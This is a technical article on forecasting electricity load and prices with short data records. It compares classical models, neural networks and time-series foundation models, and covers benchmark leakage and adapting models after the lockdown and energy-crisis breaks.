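Suppose that demand follows $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $x$ holds the inputs, $f$ is the true relationship and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If a forecaster could repeat the fitting on many different training records, each would produce a slightly different model $\hat f$. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\hat f(x))^2\bigr] = \sigma^2 + \bigl(\mathbb{E}\hat f(x)-f(x)\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\hat f(x)\bigr).$$

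No model can remove the noise $\sigma^2$. The squared bias is large when a model is too simple for the true relationship, and the variance is large when a model is so flexible that it fits chance patterns in its training data.

For a linear regression with $k$ coefficients and $n$ independent observations, the variance is about $\sigma^2 k/n$. If a small regression has 10 coefficients and a squared bias of $0.1\sigma^2$, and a large one has 200 coefficients and no bias, then after a year of daily observations the small model's error beyond the noise is about $0.13\sigma^2$ and the large model's is about $0.55\sigma^2$. The large model becomes more accurate only after 1,900 days, a little over five years.

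Networks don't follow this formula exactly, because penalties and early stopping limit their weights, but the same trade-off can appear as they grow. Moosbrugger, Seiler and colleagues (2025), in *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities*, trained networks of different sizes on a year of demand from groups of 50 London households. The LSTM's MAE was 19.2 percent of the average load with about 100 weights, 10.8 percent with 5,000 and 12.5 percent with 80,000. The transformer's error varied far less, staying between 10.8 and 11.3 percent from 200 weights to 80,000, so the number of weights is only a rough guide to how much data a network needs.

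The number of observations can mislead too. A year of hourly data has 8,760 values, but neighbouring hours are alike. If the deviations from normal load follow an autoregression with $\varphi = 0.9$, a year of them determines their average no more precisely than

$$8{,}760 \times \frac{1-0.9}{1+0.9} \approx 461$$

independent values would. For anything seasonal the count is lower still. A year contains one winter, perhaps with a single severe cold spell, and one Christmas. Moosbrugger and colleagues' networks had a training year that included Christmas 2012, and their errors still peaked at Christmas 2013. On one of those days a transformer's forecast was too high from noon to midnight, and its error reached 37 percent, compared with around 10 percent on most days that autumn.

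### Where records run short

A new office building has no meter readings, and the first ones arrive while tenants are still moving in. A new wind farm has weather forecasts and the manufacturer's power curve, but no record of how its turbines slow the wind for one another or how often they break down. When Germany and Austria split their shared price zone in October 2018, forecasters had years of joint prices but none for Austria alone. Europe's switch to 15-minute auction prices in 2025 also left forecasters without a history of the exact product they had to forecast.

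Sometimes the data exist but the forecaster can't get them. Obermeier and colleagues point out that much of the data on critical infrastructure is confidential, and that network companies, traders and suppliers each hold part of it. For a single heat pump or a small charging station, a separate model may also cost more to build and maintain than it is worth.

### Shortening the record step by step

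Moosbrugger and colleagues tested the models on October to December 2013 and varied how many of the preceding months they were trained on. Each model forecast the next day's 24 hourly loads for 20 randomly drawn groups of 50 households. Its inputs were the calendar, the weather of the previous 24 hours, and the load one, two and three weeks earlier. The networks were an LSTM, a transformer and xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM. The team compared them with a forecast that repeats the load from seven days earlier and with a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the 40 most similar hours in the training record. The table gives the MAE as a percentage of average load.

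| Training data | Repeat last week | Nearest neighbours | LSTM | xLSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12.8 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| 4 months | 12.8 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| 6 months | 12.8 | 16.4 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| 9 months | 12.8 | 12.6 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| 12 months | 12.8 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| 15 months | 12.8 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 10.9 |

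The networks need between six and nine months of training data to match a forecast that repeats the previous week's values. With a full year of data, their errors are about 15 percent lower than that forecast's, and another three months bring no further improvement.

However, the records differ in season as well as length. The six-month record runs from April to September, so it contains no winter, and the nine-month record adds January to March. The nearest-neighbour method has no weights to train, yet its error also falls sharply with the longer record, from 16.4 to 12.6 percent. The missing winter may therefore matter more than having three fewer months of data. A community that started recording in another month could easily find the crossing at a different record length.

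The experiment also did not include a fitted statistical model. A temperature regression trained on data from April to September could have used some cool spring days to estimate how heating demand rises as temperature falls, then extrapolated that relationship into winter. On the shorter records, it might have had lower errors than both the networks and the weekly repeat.

Even where the networks were more accurate, the extra accuracy saved little money. Moosbrugger and colleagues simulated a shared battery that charges when power is cheap. For 50 households, the best network's forecasts cut energy costs by 8.06 percent and the nearest-neighbour forecasts by 8.01 percent. The battery responds mainly to prices, which the exchange publishes a day ahead. They expect load forecasts to matter more when the aim is to reduce peaks.

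Longer records don't guarantee that a network will do better than a classical model. In *A Statistical Framework for District Energy Long-term Electric Load Forecasting*, the best LSTMs had an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.88 with nine years of training data, and several statistical models had higher values. Both the LSTM and the statistical models had larger test errors with three or five years of training data than with one. The test periods also differed in length, so the extra years may not have caused the larger errors. Still, old data can mislead a model if a district has since changed.

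*Load Forecasting on a Highly Sparse Electrical Load Dataset Using Gaussian Interpolation* provides weak evidence that an LSTM can manage with few real observations. Biswas, Faisal and colleagues (2025) forecast the load of a university campus in Dhaka from a record with about 62 percent of its values missing. Their LSTM had a mean absolute percentage error of 10.7 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for what they call a seasonal ARIMA, although the settings they list for it contain no seasonal terms. They filled the gaps with random draws from a normal curve for each hour, apparently before separating the test data. Many of the "true" values in the test would then be random numbers, for which the best possible forecast is the hourly average.

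### Borrowing data from other series

A forecaster with many short records can train one model on all of them. Each series $i$ is first divided by its typical size $s_i$, so that large customers don't dominate, and a single set of weights $w$ then has to fit them all:

$$\min_w \sum_i \sum_t \mathrm{error}\!\left(\frac{y_{i,t}}{s_i},\; f_w\!\left(\frac{\text{recent history of } i}{s_i}\right)\right).$$

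Pooling households reduces the variance, because one household's odd habits tend to cancel out another's. It reduces the variance from weather and holidays less, because these affect all the households at once.

*Short-Term Density Forecasting of Low-Voltage Load using Bernstein-Polynomial Normalizing Flows* (2022) trained several models on between 36 and 1,819 households and found that accuracy stopped improving at around 1,091. Every model was more accurate on new households during the training period than on the training households in a later period. The paper concludes that seasonal changes mattered more than differences in individual behaviour. This limits what extra households can add, since a year of data contains only one winter regardless of how many households it covers.

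In transfer learning, the forecaster trains a network on data from a similar site, or on artificial data, and then continues training on the few observations from the new site. Moosbrugger and colleagues pretrained their networks on synthetic standard profiles of German electricity use. With two months of real London data, pretraining lowered the networks' errors by an average of 2 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the LSTM, whose error fell from 18.4 to 14.9 percent, still above the weekly repeat forecast's 12.8 percent. With four months of data, pretraining helped the LSTM but slightly hurt the other two networks, and with a full year it helped none of them.

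The results look better for a new price zone. In Elashhab and colleagues' study, the best network trained only on other European markets predicted German prices about as accurately as the best one trained on German data. Neighbouring markets share much of their weather and fuel costs, which probably makes their data more useful for training than a standard profile is for a household.

In 2023, Emami, Sahu and Graf pretrained networks on a far larger scale with BuildingsBench, which contains 900,000 simulated American buildings and more than 1,900 real ones for testing. Networks trained only on the simulations forecast the electricity load of real commercial buildings surprisingly well, although adding more simulated buildings brought diminishing returns. Fine-tuning on a building's own data improved the forecasts for most buildings. Foundation models extend this approach to time series of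 every kind.

### Foundation models on 54 energy datasets

Obermeier and colleagues' FETS benchmark covers 54 series in nine categories, from national load to electric car charging. Every model forecast 96, 192 and 288 steps ahead. Most of the data come in 15-minute steps, so these horizons are one, two and three days. The Californian series have 5-minute steps, which shortens the horizons to between 8 and 24 hours. The foundation models received 672, 2,000 or 8,000 past values. With 35 starting points for each combination, this makes $54 \times 3 \times 3 \times 35 = 17{,}010$ experiments per model.

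The tree ensembles were trained on all the available history of each series. Most of the weather inputs were archived forecasts available at the time, which keeps later information out of the test. Standard XGBoost forecast recursively, while a second version predicted all steps at once. The table gives the median NRMSE.

| Category | Chronos-2, past values only | Chronos-2 with covariates | XGBoost, step by step | XGBoost, all steps together | Random forest |
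|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National and company load | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0.108 |
| Single homes and small groups | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.985 | 0.783 | 1.00 |
| Wind and solar | 0.562 | 0.347 | 0.508 | 0.596 | 0.603 |
| Coal, gas and batteries | 0.404 | 0.355 | 0.494 | 0.406 | 0.711 |
| Prices | 0.331 | 0.308 | 0.462 | 0.465 | 0.456 |
| Power lines and local grids | 0.441 | 0.379 | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.534 |
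| Heat | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.916 | 0.892 | 0.907 |
| Car charging | 0.748 | 0.740 | 0.838 | 0.845 | 0.906 |
| Balancing services | 2.45 | 2.45 | 3.71 | 2.55 | 3.58 |
| All experiments | 0.573 | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.644 | 0.696 |

Over all experiments, Chronos-2 with covariates has a median 23 percent below standard XGBoost's and 32 percent below the random forest's. Its lead over all the tree ensembles was significant in a test based on the models' rankings. TiRex-2, a foundation model related to the LSTM, reached 0.474, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

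Weather forecasts account for much of Chronos-2's lead in predicting wind and solar power. They cut its error by 38 percent, and without them it did worse than XGBoost. They made no useful difference for single homes. No model came close to a useful forecast for balancing services, the reserves that operators call on to correct sudden imbalances, because the typical error was more than twice the typical size of the values being forecast.

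Part of the tree models' higher error came from feeding predictions back in as inputs, as a comparison of the two versions of XGBoost shows. Predicting all steps together lowered XGBoost's error for homes from 0.985 to 0.783, slightly better than Chronos-2 with covariates, and brought it close to Chronos-2 for balancing services. But Chronos-2's error was still lower than that of the best tree ensemble in each of the other categories, by about 32 percent for prices and for wind and solar, and 27 percent for national and company load.

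Chronos-2 has a low median error, but it isn't the best choice for every series. Obermeier and colleagues counted how often each of their 13 model configurations had the lowest error in an experiment. The tree ensembles together came first in about 19 percent of the experiments, and Chronos-2 with covariates in 11 percent. Fine-tuned Chronos-2 came first more often than any other single configuration, in 18 percent, but its overall median error was 0.599, well above the 0.472 of the version without fine-tuning. On national and company load, fine-tuning raised the median error from 0.038 to 0.140.

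The problem is again a short data record. Obermeier and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 on one series at a time, although its developers recommend fine-tuning only with roughly a hundred series or more. The team suspects that the model either overfitted the new series or lost some of what it had learned in pretraining.

Better tuning might have made the tree models stronger baselines. Obermeier and colleagues gave XGBoost and the random forest up to 250 tuning trials per quantile, but tuned them on at most 5,000 time steps, about 52 days of 15-minute data. They chose the settings that performed best on the last fifth of those steps, about ten days. Such a short validation period can easily favour settings that suit one spell of weather. Settings chosen by training on only 4,000 steps may also be too conservative for the final models, which were trained on the full history.

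The team also didn't retrain the trees during the test, while the foundation models received the latest values with every forecast. This probably hurt the trees less than the limited tuning did, because they also received recent values as inputs and the test lasted only about 47 days for most series. A drawback of such a short test is that most series were tested in only part of one season. On a few series that spanned a year, though, the team found that the season had no notable effect on the results.

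FETS includes no statistical models and no LSTM or transformer trained from scratch for the task. Its results give a company that relies on lightly tuned trees good reason to try Chronos-2, but they are much less informative for a utility with a well-maintained GAM.

A foundation model's accuracy stopped improving at about 2,000 past values, or three weeks of 15-minute data, so a new wind farm could have a competitive forecast within its first month. But three weeks of data from October would not include a hard frost or Christmas, so the first forecasts for those conditions would rely on patterns from other sites.

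### Foundation models against classical price models

*Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Hornek, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) includes some of the statistical baselines that FETS lacks. The team used six families of foundation models to forecast 2024 day-ahead prices in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Every model used only past prices. The strongest classical method was MSTL, which splits a series into a trend, a daily pattern, a weekly pattern and a remainder, and extends them into the next day. The team refitted it every day on 12 weeks of prices.

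In Germany, MSTL had a mean absolute error of 20.7 euros per megawatt-hour, compared with 21.2 for a penalised linear regression, 21.5 for Chronos-Bolt Small, one of the better foundation models, and 27.8 for repeating the previous day. Chronos-Bolt Small was significantly more accurate than MSTL in France, but no foundation model significantly outperformed MSTL in the other four countries. The older Chronos-T5 models were mostly no more accurate than repeating the previous day.

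The results of this study are closer to a draw between the best models on each side than to the consistent win for task-specific machine learning that Obermeier and colleagues describe. Several versions of Chronos-Bolt were significantly more accurate than the linear regression in France and Austria. Nearest neighbours and support vector regression, two other machine learning methods, also had higher errors than Chronos-Bolt.

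The foundation models also received only one week of hourly prices, or 168 values, and no model had wind or load forecasts. Ben Amor and Ziel's hybrid, which had both kinds of forecast, reached an MAE of 13.0 euros in Germany over a partly overlapping period. That is nearly 8 euros lower than MSTL's MAE, a far larger gap than any among Hornek and colleagues' leading models, so the choice of inputs seems to matter more here than the choice between MSTL and a foundation model.

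Pan and Ezzat (2026), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested newer models that used load, solar output, and gas and fuel prices as inputs. They trained the models that needed it on prices from 2022 to 2024 and tested on 2025. CING-LEAR in the table is a newer model related to LEAR.

| Model | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Average of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR | 3.92 | 5.47 |
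| Chronos-2 with covariates | 4.11 | 5.72 |
| CING-LEAR | 4.20 | 5.84 |
| ARIMA with automatic settings | 4.64 | 6.54 |
| Chronos-2, past prices only | 4.70 | 6.81 |
| DNN | 4.94 | 6.82 |
| LEAR | 5.02 | 7.09 |
| Seasonal naive | 5.79 | 8.49 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 7.84 | 10.64 |

Chronos-2 outperforms the best specialised linear model by about 2 percent when it has covariates, but does worse than an automatic ARIMA without them. Averaging the forecasts of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR lowers the MAE by a further 4 percent, so a foundation model can be useful even to a trader who plans to keep using a linear model.

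Most of the networks trained for the task did badly, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer had a much larger error than the seasonal naive forecast. Three years should be enough data for it to beat that baseline, so poor tuning is a more likely cause than a short record. A Temporal Fusion Transformer had the lowest error in Elashhab and colleagues' first German test.

Pan and Ezzat also ran the foundation models on the price track of the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition. The best of them, Toto, would have placed eighth.

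A household-load benchmark by Meyer, Zapata Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) addresses another gap in FETS by comparing foundation models with transformers trained from scratch. Obermeier and colleagues report that the zero-shot models could match the trained transformers, particularly with a longer history. Hornek and colleagues give a more favourable account, in which TimesFM, a foundation model, outperformed the trained models. The benchmark used no weather data and included no tree ensembles. It supports pretraining as a substitute for a long local record, at least when the alternative is another neural network.

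### When the test data were already in the training data

A zero-shot test is fair only if the model hasn't already learned from the test data. This is hard to guarantee, because developers gather training data from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced 401 datasets through the publications on 22 foundation models and found that only 6 percent had never been used to train any of the models. For example, Lag-Llama was pretrained on a set of Australian electricity demand data that was used as a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM.

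Renaming makes such overlaps hard to find. One dataset of customers' electricity use appears in different archives as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL". Other datasets appear rescaled or at a different time resolution.

Leakage can also be indirect. Suppose a model is tested on forecasting the output of a Danish wind farm during a storm in January 2022, and its training data include a neighbouring farm over the same days. Even though the test series is not in the training data, the model may have learned how that storm developed, which a real forecaster would not have known.

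Two experiments outside energy indicate how large this effect can be. In the first, Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro with a model trained on bus, road and train traffic. The MAE was 439 when the training data for the other series stopped before the test period and 248, or 43 percent lower, when it extended into that period. These series were all closely related, so this reduction is probably near the upper end of what to expect.

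Meyer and colleagues then tested a case where related series made up a smaller share of the training data. They trained small transformers on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and tested them on the S&P 500, which they had left out of training. Including the 2020 crash in the training data for the seven indices lowered the error during the crash by about 12 percent but made almost no difference to the rest of the test period.

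In the Bernstein-polynomial study of household load, the models did better on households they had not been trained on during the training period than on any household afterwards. This may be because the training data reflected the weather and holidays of those days. The later period may also have been harder to forecast.

Direct leakage had a smaller effect in the one case where researchers checked it value by value. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found 299 stretches of American rain-gauge records in the files used to train the original Chronos. Chronos did slightly worse on these than on records from nearby gauges that were not in the files. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, the researchers estimated that leakage could plausibly have lowered the model's error score by at most about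 5 to 6 percent.

A second experiment helps explain why. Yang and colleagues added copies of known series to the training data and counted how many times a model had to process a copy before its forecasts of that series improved noticeably. Chronos needed about 8 to 20 exposures, depending on the model's size, whereas ordinary pretraining covers each day of a record about once. TimesFM also responded to near-copies and to mixtures of the test series with others, but Moirai, another foundation model, showed no effect even after 320 exposures, so finding no effect in one model doesn't rule it out in another. The 5 to 6 percent limit also leaves out indirect leakage, because gauges outside the training files had recorded many of the same storms as the gauges in them.

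In energy, the evidence is less direct. Toto was the best foundation model on the 2014 competition prices but third of four on the 2025 prices, well behind Chronos-2. Leakage of the older prices into Toto's training data would produce this pattern, but so would a difference between the two markets. Yang and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with rainfall. Rainfall recorded after Chronos's release was easier to forecast than older rainfall, by about twice the difference they were trying to measure.

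Obermeier and colleagues found none of their 54 datasets among the training sources that developers have disclosed. They also repeated the comparison on the series least likely to have leaked, including private heating and industrial data. On these series, Chronos-2's median error was 0.38 and XGBoost's was 0.46, a lead of 17 percent, compared with 23 percent on the full set. Direct leakage is therefore unlikely to explain most of the lead over XGBoost. Indirect leakage is harder to exclude, because the training data could contain a related series from the same dates without containing any of the 54 datasets.

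## What happens when demand, prices or weather differ from the training data?

Classical models and neural networks both forecast badly after a sudden change in behaviour if nobody updates them, and both recover when forecasters re-estimate some of their coefficients every day. In tests from the pandemic and the European energy crisis, how forecasters updated a model mattered about as much as whether it was a neural network or a linear model. Weather hotter or colder than any in the training data poses a different problem because models must extrapolate, and linear models, neural networks and tree ensembles do this in different ways.

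### Changed inputs and changed relationships

A model learns from pairs of inputs $x$, such as temperature and weekday, and outcomes $y$, such as load. The probability of seeing a given pair is

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x),$$

and either factor can change. On an afternoon of 43 degrees in a city that has never passed 38, the inputs have changed but people may still respond to heat as before. During a lockdown, a mild Tuesday in March has ordinary inputs, but offices are closed and the usual load for such a day no longer applies. The relationship $p(y\mid x)$ has changed.

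The same event can be an unusual input or a change in the relationship between inputs and price, depending on which inputs the model has. A gas plant that turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity burns 2 MWh of gas for each MWh of electricity it sells. If gas rises from 20 to 100 euros per MWh, the plant's fuel cost per MWh of electricity rises from 40 to 200 euros. If the gas price is one of the model's inputs, its value is unusual but its relationship to the electricity price is the same as before. If it isn't, the relationship between the model's inputs and the price has changed, because the same load and wind now lead to a much higher price.

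A forecaster can spot unusual inputs before making the forecast by comparing them with the training data. A change in the relationship between the inputs and the quantity being forecast usually shows up only after the first bad forecasts, and the model then needs new data or someone's judgement.

### Forecasting beyond the hottest day on record

In the earlier example of a city, each degree above 18 adds 40 MW of air conditioning. If the city's load at 18 degrees is 3,000 MW and tomorrow's forecast is 41 degrees, a temperature regression trained on data that stop at 36 degrees extends its line and predicts $3{,}000 + 40\times 23 = 3{,}920$ MW.

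In a ReLU network, each node outputs its weighted sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise. With temperature as the only input and one hidden layer, the forecast is

$$\hat y = b+\sum_i v_i\max(0,\;w_iT+c_i).$$

Each node adds one kink, so the forecast is a chain of straight pieces and continues in a straight line beyond the last kink. The slope of that last piece may depend on a handful of very hot days. For example, one training run might put the last kink at 33 degrees with a slope of 55 MW per degree after it, while another puts the kink in the same place but with a slope of 25.

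A tree ensemble predicts averages of past outcomes. If its last branch covers all training days above 34 degrees, and those days averaged 35 degrees and 3,680 MW of demand, it predicts 3,680 MW for every day above 34 degrees, including days hotter than any in the training data.

| Model | Forecast at 36 degrees (MW) | Forecast at 41 degrees (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature regression | 3,720 | 3,920 |
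| ReLU network, first run | 3,765 | 4,040 |
| ReLU network, second run | 3,675 | 3,800 |
| Tree ensemble | 3,680 | 3,680 |

The two networks' forecasts differ by 90 MW at the edge of the training data and by 240 MW five degrees beyond it. A test on ordinary summer days would show little difference between them.

Which of these forecasts is most accurate depends on how load responds to further heat. If load keeps rising by 40 MW per degree, the regression is correct and the tree ensemble is 240 MW too low. But once every air conditioner in the city is running at full power, more heat can't add much load. If that happens at 37 degrees, the true load at 41 is 3,760 MW, so the tree ensemble is only 80 MW too low and the regression is 160 MW too high. The regression's advantage is that an engineer can see what it assumes and change it. A GAM is almost as transparent. Its temperature curve usually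 continues in a straight line from the last data point, though the slope there is also estimated from few days.

LSTMs behave more like trees at the extremes. Each element of an LSTM's output $h_t$ is a gate value between 0 and 1 multiplied by a tanh value between −1 and 1, so it always lies between −1 and 1. A linear final layer with weights $w_i$ and intercept $b$ therefore cannot forecast more than $b+\sum_i|w_i|$. This limit may be well above the highest load in training, but the forecast flattens as it approaches the limit.

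Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by predicting the change from the last known load, as some of Bansal's models did. If load is at a record 4,000 MW and a tree ensemble predicts a rise of 100 MW, the forecast is 4,100 MW, higher than any load in the training data. Some transformers, including PatchTST, similarly subtract the recent average from the input and add it back to the forecast. Both methods help with an unfamiliar level of load, but the predicted response to an unfamiliar temperature is still a guess.

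### The French lockdown

The pandemic changed the relationship between the calendar and demand within days. EDF, the main French supplier, uses GAMs as its leading forecasting tool. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) report that the models' error, normally around 1 percent, was around 5 percent in the first weeks of the lockdown, and that experts had to correct the forecasts.

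The study's GAM consists of a separate model for each half-hour of the day, fitted to data from 2012 to August 2019. The table lists its mean absolute percentage error alongside that of ARIMA and several adapted versions. The Kalman filter re-estimates a model's coefficients as each new observation arrives.

| Model | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
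| ARIMA | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
| GAM, fixed | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| GAM with Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| GAM with Kalman filter and a break at the lockdown | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| GAM, fine-tuned | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Weighted average of all models | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The fixed GAM's error more than tripled, while ARIMA's rose by only a third. ARIMA adjusts to a new level of load more easily because it relies on recent load. But it was so inaccurate to begin with that the GAM still had a lower error in the worst month.

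The GAM failed even though its inputs included the load of the previous day and the previous week. It had learned how load normally changes from one day to the next, for example that Monday's is well above Sunday's. During the lockdown every day looked like a Saturday, so the jump it predicted for Monday did not happen. Obst and colleagues fine-tuned the model by adjusting all its coefficients in small steps to fit the new data, but only the coefficients for past load changed noticeably. These fell for working days, most of all for Monday, and rose for Saturday.

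The Kalman version keeps the GAM's curves fixed and multiplies each by a factor that the filter re-estimates. This lowered the error in the first month from 4.83 to 3.66 percent. When a person also gave the filter the date of the break, the error fell to 2.73 percent, so that date accounted for almost half of the total improvement.

Neither method helps on the first day of a break, when there are no new data. The team therefore used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They fine-tuned a similar GAM on Italian load, scaled the resulting changes to the size of the French system and added them to the French coefficients. On the first two days of the French lockdown, this adjusted model had an RMSE of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the fixed GAM. But demand recovered faster in Italy than in France, and from mid-April the adjusted model's error was 6.09 percent, about twice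 that of the fixed GAM.

One of the averaged models treated every day as a Saturday. Its own error in the first month was 6.09 percent, worse than the fixed GAM's, but including it lowered the error of the averaged forecast from 3.01 to 2.54 percent because its low forecasts partly offset the other models' high ones.

All the models received observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so their errors are lower than they would be in real forecasting. The study did not test a neural network.

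### How a Kalman filter updates a model

The filter treats the coefficients $\theta_t$ as quantities that can drift from one day to the next:

$$y_t=\theta_t^{\top}x_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_t.$$

Here $x_t$ holds the inputs, $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\eta_t$ is the drift, with covariance $Q$. The filter also keeps track of how uncertain its current estimate is, in a covariance $P_t$. When the actual load arrives, it corrects the estimate in proportion to the forecast's miss:

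$$\hat\theta_{t+1}=\hat\theta_t+K_t\,(y_t-\hat\theta_t^{\top}x_t),\qquad K_t=\frac{P_tx_t}{x_t^{\top}P_tx_t+\sigma^2}.$$

The factor $K_t$ is called the gain. Suppose the model has a single coefficient, the general level of load, so $x_t=1$. If the variance of the estimate is 1 and the variance of the noise is 4, the gain is $1/(1+4)=0.2$. Only the ratio of the two variances matters. If a forecast is 50 MW too low, the filter raises the estimate by 10 MW and treats the other 40 MW as noise.

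Each observation lowers the variance of the filter's estimate, here from 1 to 0.8. With no drift, the next gain is $0.8/4.8\approx0.17$, the one after that is 0.14, and the gain keeps shrinking until new data hardly change the estimate. With a drift variance of 0.2, the variance returns to 1 every day, so the gain stays at 0.2 and the filter does the same thing as exponential smoothing with $\alpha=0.2$.

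After a permanent drop of 50 MW, a gain of 0.2 still leaves an error of 26 MW after three updates and 5 MW after ten. To declare a break, forecasters raise the variance for one day. With a variance of 16, the gain is $16/20=0.8$, and one update reduces the error to 10 MW. But with a gain this high, an ordinary random miss of 50 MW would push the next forecast 40 MW in the wrong direction, so forecasters can't use it all the time.

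The same update works for a neural network, because the last layer of a forecasting network is usually a linear regression on the outputs of the layer before it. If the forecaster freezes the earlier layers, those outputs become $x_t$ and the last layer's weights become $\theta_t$. If two nodes output 1 and 0.5, and their weights are uncorrelated with a variance of 1 each, the gains are $1/5.25\approx0.19$ and $0.5/5.25\approx0.10$. A 50 MW miss then raises the first weight by 9.5 and the second by 4.8. The weight on a node that outputs zero would not change.

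Updating only the last layer is fast and needs little data, but it can only reweight patterns the network has already learned. If no node responds to the difference between working at home and working at the office, the update can't create such a node.

### A competition on load after the break

In early 2021, entrants in a competition had to forecast the load of an undisclosed place with an average demand of 1.1 gigawatts, 16 to 40 hours ahead. De Vilmarest and Goude (2021) describe their winning method in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*. They fitted an autoregression, a linear regression, a generalized additive model (GAM) and a small feed-forward network to data up to January 2020, then used Kalman filters to adapt them to later data. The network had two hidden layers of 15 and 10 nodes, and the filter updated only its last layer.

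The table shows mean absolute errors in megawatts for the test period, 18 January to 16 February 2021.

| Version | Autoregression | Linear regression | GAM | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients fixed | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Filter without drift | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Filter without drift, break in March 2020 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Drift estimated before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
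| Drift estimated before 2020, plus the break | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Larger drift, chosen on 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Drift re-estimated continually | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

The fixed models were less accurate than the top row suggests, because every forecast in the table includes a correction that adapts to new data even when the model is fixed. The correction predicts the next errors from those of the last 24 available hours. It cut the fixed network's error by 57 percent in the test period, which implies an error of about 39 MW without it. That is nearly twice the uncorrected network's error of 21.2 MW in the two months before the pandemic. The GAM's error was 20.7 MW in those two months, and it was large in the test period even with the correction.

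Adaptation with the best filter lowered the GAM's error from 22.7 to 12.4 MW and the network's from 16.7 to 12.3 MW, leaving the two almost equal. The plain linear regression did better than either, at 11.2 MW. A difference of about 1 MW over 30 days in a single place is weak evidence that linear models are superior, but these results also give no sign that a network copes better with a break when the other models are adapted too.

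A filter that allowed a single break and no drift afterwards did worse than no filter, raising the GAM's error to 28.4 MW and the network's to 35.4 MW. It gives data from the first lockdown as much weight as last week's, which may be why it did so badly by the following January. De Vilmarest and Goude note that the larger drift, which gave the best results in the test, had not been the best choice on earlier data. Continually re-estimating the drift avoids this choice, and the error was only 0.1 to 0.3 MW higher than with the larger drift.

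During the competition, the winners kept changing how they combined their forecasts, and they finished with an error of 10.84 MW. Keeping their first combination throughout would have lowered it to 10.51 MW.

De Vilmarest and Goude's network has only 25 hidden nodes and takes a fixed list of inputs. An LSTM or transformer with a linear final layer could use the same update, but the competition result doesn't show how well the update would work in those models.

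### Data centres and other large new loads

Growth in data centres causes a milder version of the same problem, because the same weather and weekday now go with a higher load. Suppose a 300 MW data centre starts up overnight and runs at a constant rate. A fixed temperature regression will keep forecasting 300 MW too low. A model that gives yesterday's load a weight of 0.7, and has no other input reflecting recent load, will pick up 210 MW of the increase, so its forecasts will stay 90 MW too low until someone refits it. A filter with a gain of 0.2 on the level of load will still forecast about 98 MW too low after five updates.

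If the data centre grows gradually, by $r$ megawatts a day, the filter's forecast settles at $r/K$ megawatts below the true load, where $K$ is the filter's gain. With growth of 2 MW a day and a gain of 0.2, the forecast settles 10 MW too low.

Unlike a lockdown, a new data centre usually comes with a connection date and a planned size, so a utility can forecast its load separately and add it to the forecast for everyone else. The utility must also subtract the site's consumption from the recent load history. Otherwise, if a network or autoregression uses total load as an input, the forecast will include the data centre twice. This method works with both GAMs and transformers, but it requires separate metering and a realistic plan from the customer. If the utility assumes a site will use its full 300 MW of capacity and it uses 120 MW in its first year, the combined forecast will be 180 MW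 too high.

### The energy crisis of 2021 to 2023

From the autumn of 2021, gas prices pushed European electricity prices far above anything in recent training data. In *Electricity Price Forecasting: Bridging Linear Models, Neural Networks and Online Learning*, El Mahtout and Ziel (2026) tested their hybrid model on German day-ahead prices before, during and after the crisis. The model adds a linear regression to a feed-forward network with one hidden layer. It starts each day's training from the previous day's weights and uses a window of recent days whose length they tuned in advance. They compared it with LEAR, the DNN of Lago and colleagues, and a GAM, all updated daily with load, renewable and fuel price inputs.

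The crisis period in the table runs from September 2021 to mid-January 2023. The period before it lasts about eight months, and the period after it about a year. Errors are in euros per megawatt-hour.

| Model | MAE before | MAE in crisis | MAE after | RMSE in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, average of ten versions | 5.94 | 24.31 | 11.51 | 33.62 |
| Hybrid, single version | 6.19 | 24.81 | 12.27 | 34.52 |
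| DNN | 6.56 | 29.76 | 17.73 | 43.81 |
| LEAR | 7.88 | 32.54 | 17.01 | 44.73 |
| GAM | 7.21 | 33.11 | 16.34 | 46.68 |

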